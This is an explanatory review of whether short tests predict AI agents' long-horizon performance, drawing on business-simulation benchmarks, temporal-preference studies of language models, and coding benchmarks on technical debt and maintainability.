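False reversals are common when the gaps between agents are small. Suppose agent B is better than agent A on both a short and a long test, each time by one standard error of the measured difference. Each test has a 16 per cent chance of ranking A first, so the chance that the two tests disagree is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27 per cent. If the agents are equally good, the chance of disagreement is 50 per cent.

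Business simulations are especially prone to chance changes in ranking because one model's results can vary widely between runs. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max ended its worst simulated year with $6,290 and its best with $358,790, even though the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way. Averaging several runs makes rankings more stable. In *CEO Arena* (2026), single runs put some of the nine agents in a different order, but the average of three runs reproduced the ranking from the main evaluation. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models ten times each, and rankings from separate sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.898.

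So even two halves of the same long test don't agree perfectly. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations that each test has with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.9, a short and a long test that measure exactly the same thing will have an observed correlation of about 0.9, and an observed 0.75 implies a true correlation of about 0.83.

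### Endurance and delayed costs

Longer tasks mainly test endurance. An agent that has to complete four web tasks in a row has more chances to make a mistake, but it gains nothing on the first task by damaging the fourth. Even a far-sighted agent can fail because its errors compound. None of HORIZON's seven categories describes an agent that accepts a later loss for an early gain.

To test that choice, an evaluation needs a delayed harm, such as customers leaving after repeated shortages. Results from *Beyond pass@1* and HORIZON show that scores on short tests can miss later failures, but they are only indirect evidence on whether an agent neglects the future. StoreBench tests this more directly, because ignored returns lead to fines, but its score doesn't separate the effect of delayed consequences from everything else that happens in a year.

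### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would run the same models in the same world and score them at several cut-offs. Results from CEO-BENCH, the software-company simulation, suggest that the rankings might change. Chen and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 building a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 early on, then losing every customer partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller base to the end. A ranking by number of customers would have reversed. Similarly, in a chart of Vending-Bench 2 balances described by AI Engineer (2026), GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 late in the year.

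Scoring one long run at several dates takes almost no extra work, but the early scores can penalise sensible spending. An agent that expects to run a shop for a year has good reason to spend heavily in the first month, which would lower its score on day 30. Evaluators would therefore also need separate runs in which they told the agent that the test ended on day 30. A third set of runs, with the delayed cost switched off, would show whether a reversal in the rankings came from that cost or from declining performance over a long job.

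The main obstacle to detecting a reversal is the number of runs required. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation requires about 64 runs per agent, by the same rule as for trials with people. Those runs would cost about $13,600 per model at $213 each, the price of a run of the wholesale simulation with GPT-6 Astra. A reversal also has to be clear at both cut-offs, and if the two results were independent, the chance of detecting both gaps would be only 64 per cent. The published rankings use far fewer runs; StoreBench, for example, has nine full-year runs per model.

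## Is the agent short-sighted, or does it fail for another reason?

In the opening example, agent A understocked its shop and lost its customers. Short-sightedness could explain this, but the shop's accounts would be the same if the agent had never noticed the empty shelves, or had noticed falling sales and blamed the weather. It might also have planned to order more and not done it, or spent so much on one product that it couldn't afford the others. These faults need different remedies, and the final score doesn't show which one occurred.

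A test can narrow down the cause by checking each step between the first warning and the final result.

| What went wrong | How a test can detect it |
|---|---|
| The agent missed the warning | Check which records it looked up |
| It misread the cause | Compare its written explanation with the simulator's rules |
| It knew what to do but didn't do it | Compare its notes with its next orders |
| Its decisions worked against each other | Trace which cost cancelled the benefit |
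| It cared too little about the later loss | Tell it about the loss and see whether it still takes the early gain |

Only the last row describes an agent that prefers early rewards.

### One business in three versions

Bansal and colleagues at Oro AI designed their wholesale simulation, SMB Bench, to check several of these steps separately. The agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products for a business that supplies walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. Each morning it starts a new conversation and remembers only what it wrote in its notebook. It can query the sales records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and edit its notes, using up to 60 tool calls. Fixed rules then determine what happens during the rest of the day.

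If the warehouse can't fill a restaurant's order, the restaurant gets less than it asked for and the business pays a 5 per cent fee. The agent can prevent this by switching on "cover" for that customer. The business then buys the missing goods from a local market at 6 a.m., at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Cover usually loses money on the order itself, so its value depends on what the customer would have done over the following weeks without it.

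The researchers built six businesses and gave each one three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries have no lasting effect. In the customer-loss version, customers who receive short deliveries order less later. In the supplier-shock version, customers react the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier is also late or cancels more often.

The agent sees the same information on the first morning in all three versions. Tests have *matched conditions* when their versions look identical at the start and differ only in a delayed mechanism. If an agent buys more cover in the customer-loss version than in the normal one, it is probably responding to its customers. Without the normal version, an evaluator could mistake an agent that always grows more cautious for one that has learned from its customers.

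The simulator also allows *replay*. Researchers can restore any morning of a recorded run, change one decision and continue to day 90 with the same chance events. The difference in profit shows what that decision was worth. (The final profit includes deductions for unsellable stock and lost customers.)

Bansal and colleagues began with seven versions of each of six businesses, or 42 tasks. They kept a delayed change only if the agent could do something about it and ignoring it cost at least 0.25 per cent of normal revenue in four or more of the businesses. They also checked that an agent couldn't seem adaptable just because of a fixed habit, generous starting settings or luck.

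| Delayed change | Median cost of ignoring it, share of revenue | Businesses above the threshold | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest supplier becomes unreliable | 3.22% | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Restaurants and caterers react to shortfalls | 1.90% | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Demand falls for outside reasons | 0.24% | 2 of 6 | No |
| Products spoil sooner | 0.20% | 1 of 6 | No |
| A supplier's quality falls | 0.16% | 2 of 6 | No |
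| Walk-in shoppers react to shortfalls | 0.06% | 0 of 6 | No |

The two remaining changes and the normal version are each run in six businesses, which makes 18 tasks. The researchers chose the two changes by how much they hurt a buyer that ignored them, so the choice does not depend on which tasks language models found hard.

### Profits with and without the delayed change

Three reference policies provide a scale for judging the scores. The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the last 14 days of sales, corrected for hours when the shelf was empty. It then orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until a day and a half after delivery. It earns an average of $6,412 per quarter. A scripted expert, which has only the information available to the agent, covers every customer from the first day and combines orders to save on delivery fees. It earns $10,795. A program with full information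 about the future earns $16,923.

Sixteen models completed 859 scored runs. Only three earned more on average than the fixed buying rule: GPT-6 Astra with $7,749, Claude Fable 5.2 with $7,275, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which came between them. All three earned at least $3,000 less than the scripted expert. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-6 Luna, lost $8,667 per quarter.

Separating the normal quarters from the changed ones reveals more than these averages do.

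| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | −$5,459 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | −$3,594 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | −$7,905 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | −$12,741 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$16,171 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are $744 apart in normal quarters and $9,891 apart in changed quarters. A company that tested both models in a world where customers never react would think they were almost interchangeable. Part of the larger gap may come from the supplier shock, which the agent doesn't cause, so the table can't show how much each model lost by driving customers away.

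### Plans the agents didn't carry out

To find out why the models lost money, Bansal and colleagues examined 485 runs by nine of them. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of these, it then stocked less than 60 per cent of its forecast. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, but it kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering and had none on nine of the next ten days.

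A buyer can have good reasons to stock less than it expects to sell, such as a shortage of cash. To check for such reasons, the researchers replayed 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted, after a week of frequent shortages, that it should stock more of a product. The models had raised their orders in only 8 of these cases. When the researchers placed the orders that the notes described, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales, which is a lot for a wholesaler whose normal profit margin is about 3 per cent.

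Short-sightedness doesn't explain this failure well. Extra broccoli would have reached the shelf within days and sold soon afterwards, so even a buyer who looked only a week ahead should have ordered it.

### When customers order less

Losing a restaurant's business takes longer and is harder to trace. The nine models ran 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them (21 per cent), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In 12 of the 323 (4 per cent), it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings of writing this.

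The agent failed more often before the diagnosis than after it. In 254 quarters it never recorded the connection, and in 57 it recorded the connection but did not act in time. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, blamed outside demand on day 33 but did not switch on cover until day 71. Grok 4.7 wrote 26 of the 69 diagnoses and acted on none of them within three days. The other eight models acted on 12 of their 43 within three days.

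The 12 quarters leave out some successes, because an agent that covers every customer from the start never sees their orders fall and so has nothing to diagnose. Gemini 4 Argon covered every customer in all 18 of its customer-loss runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 16. Across the nine models, this happened in 46 of the 162 runs.

One Gemini 4 Argon run is an example of good diagnosis. The agent had covered only two of its six customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the other four, whose orders had roughly halved, and covered those four the same morning. Grok 4.7, by contrast, concluded in both the normal and customer-loss versions of one business that it had no evidence that shortfalls reduced orders. This was correct in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version the affected customers' orders fell to between 11 and 20 per cent of their usual volume.

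The researchers also used the matched conditions to test whether agents learned during the quarter. They measured how much each agent's cover increased between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters, then subtracted the increase in normal quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal ones, so its increase isn't evidence that it learned from customers' reactions. GPT-6.1 Sol's increase was 6.8 points larger in customer-loss quarters, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.8 to 17.9, and most of that difference came from two of its 18 runs. None of the nine models had an interval entirely above zero. With 18 runs per version, this test could easily miss moderate learning, and it can't detect any in agents that were already at full cover by day 14.

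These findings also depend on what the agents wrote down, and many companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had explained in its notebook why it was holding back an order, but the summaries never included the reason. DeepSeek's unsummarised reasoning included the reason in 43 of 45 cases. So an agent may understand more than the available records show.

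Some runs failed because the agent didn't save its notes. The simulator rejects notes that exceed a size limit, and Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save its whole notebook at once. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving a note. Without saved notes, the agent forgets what it learned each night, which can easily make it look short-sighted.

### Noticing a problem and paying too much to fix it

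*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures the cost of the gap between an agent's diagnosis and its actions. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It isn't told directly when any of six conditions change: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. It sees only noisy signs of them, such as waiting times for ships. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. With every order, the agent must explain in writing what it thinks is happening.

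A comparison with a program that knows the hidden conditions would mix up two faults, because the agent might lose through ignorance or through bad decisions. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference policy that sees the same weekly figures as the agent. For each condition it calculates the probability of every possible state x by Bayes' rule:

new probability of x ∝ probability of this week's signs if x is true × predicted probability of x.

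Suppose the program assigns a 10 per cent probability to port congestion, then detects a long queue, which is eight times as likely in a congested port as in a clear one. The probability of congestion rises to about 47 per cent. The program then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a small set of orders in each, and places the order with the lowest average cost.

At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores every warning sign. An agent's skill score is

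skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy).

In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the reference policy saved $2,169 by using the warning signs, and the model saved $562. The model's score was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Periods of trouble it named | Average skill | Share of correctly diagnosed weeks with a stockout |
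|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models recognised most problems, usually in the week they began. Yet Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on average than a rule that ignores all warnings. In the episodes Deb and Krishnan read closely, the models often did badly because they overspent. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in goods and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and it was selling about 20 a week. It was still paying for these decisions after the canal reopened. Spending too much now to avoid a later loss is almost the opposite of short-sightedness, but it leads to an equally bad final score.

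Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in one episode. It correctly identified congestion at the port, then stopped ordering because it had 104 units in transit. Those units were held up by the same congestion, and the agent had no stock for four weeks.

The last column of the table is a poor measure of failure to act. Even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an agent that spots a problem as it begins can't prevent a stockout in the same week. Agents also notice severe problems more readily than mild ones. All four models had more stockouts in the weeks they diagnosed correctly than in the weeks they missed.

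Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models recognize the problems well and fail mainly in their decisions. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Naming a problem is easier than judging how long it will last, and the right order depends on the duration. The reference policy uses the exact probability that each kind of trouble will continue, while the models get only a description in words. Each model also ran each of the 50 episodes only once.

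The models in STOCKTAKE named 84 to 88 per cent of problems, while those in SMB Bench linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in only 21 per cent of quarters. But STOCKTAKE's instructions describe the six conditions in advance, and the agent's actions don't affect them. In SMB Bench, the agent has to discover that its own actions caused the problem.

### Evidence the agent never looked at

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step. Its agents run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, stocking 96 products that each have five possible suppliers. The agents can see a supplier's price at once, but poor quality shows up later, through returned goods and bad reviews. Across all runs, they chose the cheapest supplier 55.6 per cent of the time and the best one 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking at random.

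Many of the agents that appear to favour immediate savings over future customers may not have detected the trade-off, because they often checked prices without checking returns or reviews. Before placing an order or changing a price, GPT-5.5 had looked at all the important kinds of evidence 97 per cent of the time, while Grok-4.3 never had. Even the most attentive model dealt with fewer than eight products a day, compared with 38 for the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal because they did not change one step at a time to measure the effect on profit.

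### Money now or more money later

Researchers can remove most of these complications by telling a model exactly what it will get and when. Economists measure people's patience in this way, and often describe the results with a *hyperbolic* formula:

value today = x / (1 + kd),

where x is the amount, d is the delay and k measures impatience.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of this kind. On this measure, the models were more patient than people, with k values between one-eighth and one-third of the human figure of about 0.013 per day. At the human k, $100 received in a month is worth about $72 today, while at the models' k values it is worth about $88 to $95.

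Earlier studies found the reverse. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than human respondents, and in *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. These studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that models have become more patient over time.

The answers may not reflect a stable preference. Although *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the hyperbolic formula closely fitted GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models' patience varied with the context. Writing out its reasoning first made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked to explain its impatient answers replied that it had estimated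 how a typical person would choose. Models don't always explain themselves accurately, but this explanation is plausible because the questions come from well-known experiments on people.

A model can also choose a later reward because it gets the timing wrong, rather than because it is patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The money had to be used by a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, were right at least 95 per cent of the time.

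*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates several of these explanations. An agent may give later rewards less weight, plan only one step ahead, choose imprecisely or repeat its last action. Increasing the later reward helps distinguish the first two. An agent that gives later rewards less weight will switch to the later reward once it is large enough, but an agent that plans only one step ahead won't switch, however large the reward is.

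Taking the early reward can also be sensible. *Why wait?* (2026) identifies the risk of never collecting a later reward as the most important source of discounting. If a business has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day, it has a 74 per cent chance of surviving for 30 days, so its owner should value a payment due in 30 days at about three-quarters of its face value. In CEO-BENCH, 25 of 48 companies went bankrupt, so some preference for early cash was reasonable.

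*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. The agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, earned one point if they ate before a simulated 20 minutes were up and two if they waited. In 19,200 attempts, 76 per cent waited. Most of the impatience came from the characters the agents were assigned. Those playing a child or someone who craved sweets gave in far more often, while almost all of those given neither an age nor a level of craving waited. The test is too easy to show how far ahead a model looks in a business, but it does show that telling a model to play a role can make it impatient.

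### Changing the instructions and the training

If an agent fails because it lacks information, telling it what to do should help. Bansal and colleagues tried this with an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They first advised the model to cover every customer unless local prices made it clearly uneconomic. They then removed the exception and explained that the extra cost was usually much smaller than the sales lost to a short delivery. They also told the model to stock no more of each product than it could sell before the price was marked down.

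In the business used for development, the model's shortfalls dropped from 513 kg to 8 kg per quarter. Its profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal quarters. Once it had clear advice, the model spent money now to keep its customers, but it did so even where they would have stayed anyway. The amounts are very uncertain because they come from two to four quarters per version and two instructions changed together.

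The researchers also tried several kinds of training. Rewarding each onion order separately lowered profit over the quarter, partly because products on the same truck share a minimum order for delivery, so the best onion order depends on what else the business is buying. Next they trained a related model, Qwen3.6-35B, to copy 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. In 17 of 24 trials it broke down before the end of the quarter, mostly because it wrote badly formed commands, and it never beat the run it started from. The records contained the successful models' actions but not their private reasoning.

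Continuing from recorded situations worked better. The researchers restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run and had Qwen3.8-27B finish the quarter four times. Each attempt scored R = 1 if it made more profit than the original run and R = 0 if it made less or broke down. The training then weighted each attempt by

A = (R − average R) / average R.

If one of the four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success gets a weight of 3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning.

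When the reward was profit in dollars, a run that broke down counted as a loss of about $65,000. One breakdown lowered the average of its group of four so much that the other three attempts looked excellent, even when they had done thousands of dollars worse than the original run.

After four rounds of training, the researchers tested the model on a business it had never seen, using the same instructions before and after.

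| Per quarter, over 12 quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times it withdrew cover during the quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of stockout effects recognised in its reasoning | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The training seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than its understanding. But the average gain of $1,489 has a 95 per cent interval from about −$700 to $3,700. The fall in severe losses depends on two quarters, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that favourable about three times in ten. The untrained model's figure for withdrawn cover may also be inflated by a single quarter, in which it switched cover off 31 times in two days.

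The trained model still lost money because it coordinated its decisions poorly. It held an average of 0.89 days of stock, although deliveries took 1.32 days, so it kept running out and buying from the local market. These emergency purchases cost $11,868 per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90 per cent of this spending occurred while ordinary suppliers still had goods that the business could have bought on credit.

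Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model failed because of their own instruction to limit stock. Of the 20 products, 12 drop in price after two days on sale, although they keep for at least a week. Those 12 products accounted for 70 per cent of the emergency spending. In 5 of the 12 quarters, the business ran short of cash and couldn't pay for some of the emergency purchases, so customers the model had spent heavily to protect received short deliveries anyway.

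## Does code that passes its tests today make later work harder?

In a business simulation, the designers decide how much harm a bad decision does later. This is less of a problem with software, because a program's own code determines how hard it is to change. An agent asked to add a feature can squeeze it into a function that is already too long, or copy 40 lines instead of reusing them. The program still passes its tests, but the next person to change it has to untangle the long function or fix the same bug in two places.

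Programmers use the term *technical debt* for code that is "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes harder or even impossible, according to a definition quoted in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025).

Most coding benchmarks can't detect an agent's technical debt. In SWE-bench, for example, the agent starts with a real project as its human developers left it and makes a requested change, which is then tested. The next task starts from human code again, so nobody has to build on what the agent wrote.

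### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier code. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint the agent writes a program from scratch, and at each later one it extends that program to meet a new specification. Every checkpoint begins in a new session, with only the code carried over.

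In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It must then extend the tool to handle JavaScript and C++, recognise patterns in code structure, make automatic corrections, and finally support three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific rules through its first version has a lot to rewrite. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design. It never sees the tests.

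The researchers measure code quality in two ways. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with each added branch. Every function f has a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions.

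Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 9 and 36 lines, and two with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each. Their masses are 54, 16 and 16, and erosion is 0. The agent then adds a feature to the largest function, which now has a CC of 12 and 64 lines. Its mass rises to 96, so erosion rises to 96 / 128, or 0.75. A small change can greatly alter the score if it moves a function across the CC threshold. Orlanski and his co-authors also tried thresholds of 8 and 12 and other weights for length, and erosion predicted success at the next checkpoint just as poorly.

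*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines.

A set of 137 patterns flags the wasteful lines. If a program has 400 lines, with 120 flagged lines and 80 duplicate lines, 40 of which are also flagged, its verbosity is (120 + 80 − 40) / 400, or 0.40.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best under the strict rule, which requires a program to pass all current and earlier tests, but it passed only 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 per cent). Erosion increased in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. By the end it handled seven command-line options with seven almost identical pairs of branches.

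The researchers applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

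The growth rates are hard to compare because one step for an agent is a whole checkpoint, while one step for a human project is the gap between two randomly sampled changes in its history. The difference in verbosity levels is more convincing, since only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. One of the 18 was Hugging Face's widely used transformers library, which scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, so a high score doesn't prove that a program is badly maintained.

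### Untidy code and the next checkpoint

Agents' code clearly gets worse by these measures, but SlopCodeBench provides only weak evidence that this makes later work harder. The pass rate on core features fell from 64.6 per cent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 per cent at the last, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. But later checkpoints may be harder regardless of the code's quality, and no agent attempted them starting from cleaner code.

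Erosion at one checkpoint had a correlation of only −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.167 with that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines of code was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Even these correlations may arise because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the tasks may also be hardest.

Asking for better code had a large effect on quality. An "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks.

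| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

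With this prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project, but it passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Each result comes from a single run, and an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail, so luck may explain some of the drop. Still, if untidy code were the main obstacle, tidier code should have helped. The code also started out better but in most cases still got worse, and only GPT-5.4's improved between the first checkpoint and the last. A prompt that asked agents to plan first reduced erosion by less, and all three models passed fewer checkpoints with it.

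### The same task from two starting points

To find out whether an agent's earlier code causes its later failures, researchers need to give it the same task with and without that code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did this with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own, with everything else kept the same.

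The researchers first replayed the developers' changes and checked that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If one of the remaining tests fails in an agent's version, the agent's code must be the cause.

Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent started from its own code. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

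| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passed all earlier tests, and new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

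All ten combinations of system and model did worse when they started from their own code. This is unlikely to be chance, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The drop in new tasks solved also grew, from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

The whole loss came from the two-thirds of cases in which the agent's code already failed earlier tests. Only 1.9 per cent of these ended with every test passing. That figure is low partly by definition, since an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it, and the agent can't see the tests. But old faults also hindered new work. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads text from a string, and its version dropped the line endings. When the next task asked for something similar elsewhere in the program, the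 agent copied its own faulty method and failed again. It succeeded at the same task when it started from the developers' code.

Most of this comes from faults that a good test would have caught at the time, rather than from technical debt in working code. In the runs that kept their own code, the agents solved only 43 per cent of first tasks on average, so most runs began the second task with something already broken. In 28 per cent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

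Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage where the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Agents also used about the same number of tokens when both attempts succeeded. The interval in the last row of the table rules out a loss of more than half a point on the combined measure, but a loss of up to 3.8 points on the new task alone is still possible. These tasks were also easier, as agents starting from the developers' code solved 54 per cent of them with all tests passing, compared with 24 per cent of the tasks in the other group. The result therefore applies mainly to work that agents already do well.

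Even when the average effect is zero, an agent's code can make later work harder in individual cases. One task asked an agent to make a scheduling program work with Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code added later in the project relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. In 36 of the 619 clean cases, the agent succeeded only when it started from the developers' code, and in 53 it succeeded only when it started from its own.

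### How both findings can be true

SlopCodeBench measures what the code looks like, while SWE-Maintain measures whether the next task succeeds. The near-zero correlation between erosion and the next pass rate in SlopCodeBench fits SWE-Maintain's result. Pan and colleagues also tested whether six properties of a change, including its length and complexity, predicted which later tasks it would hinder. None did, but with only 36 such cases, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

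The amount of agent-written code also differs greatly. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines, and the median change by its developers affects 17. Two changes of that size would alter about 2 per cent of the program, so an agent starting the third task works mostly with human code whichever history it inherits. In SlopCodeBench the agent wrote the entire program and can extend it up to seven times. At the average rate, erosion rises by about 0.05 over two extensions and 0.18 over seven. Three short tasks in an existing project may be too few for untidy code to cause trouble.

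Both benchmarks also have AI agents do the later work. People may find a 240-line function much harder to follow.

### When people inherit the code

Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

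Participants who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, 37 minutes less than those who received the other code. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower (p = 0.56). The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.2. It is therefore good evidence against a very large slowdown, but it could easily have missed a small one.

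The timings are also rough. Nearly half of the participants didn't finish in one sitting, and the researchers replaced many recorded times with the developers' own estimates. The developers who wrote code with AI had chosen to do so and included more Java beginners, so the two sets of programs differed in more than the use of AI. The trial took place between October 2024 and January 2025, when most participants used AI to complete lines of code or answer questions, and none handed the whole job to an agent.

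One change to a small program also can't show what happens over months. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in adopters − change in similar projects.

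They applied it to logarithms, so the result is a percentage. If complexity rose by 32 per cent in the adopters and by 10 per cent in the others, the estimated effect would be a 20 per cent rise (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20).

| Measure | Average effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Number of saved changes per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% |
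| Complexity of the whole program | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. An evaluation that ended after one month would have captured most of the gain in speed without showing how long the added warnings and complexity lasted.

Much of the added complexity came from the programs' greater size. In a second analysis that accounted for growth in the amount of code, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9 per cent and had no significant effect on warnings. This helps reconcile the study with Borg's trial, because each line of AI-assisted code can be about as easy to work with as a line written without AI, while the project still ends up with more lines to maintain. In Borg's first phase, the two AI users who added the most code, 10,788 and 3,094 lines, also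 received two of the highest scores for code quality.

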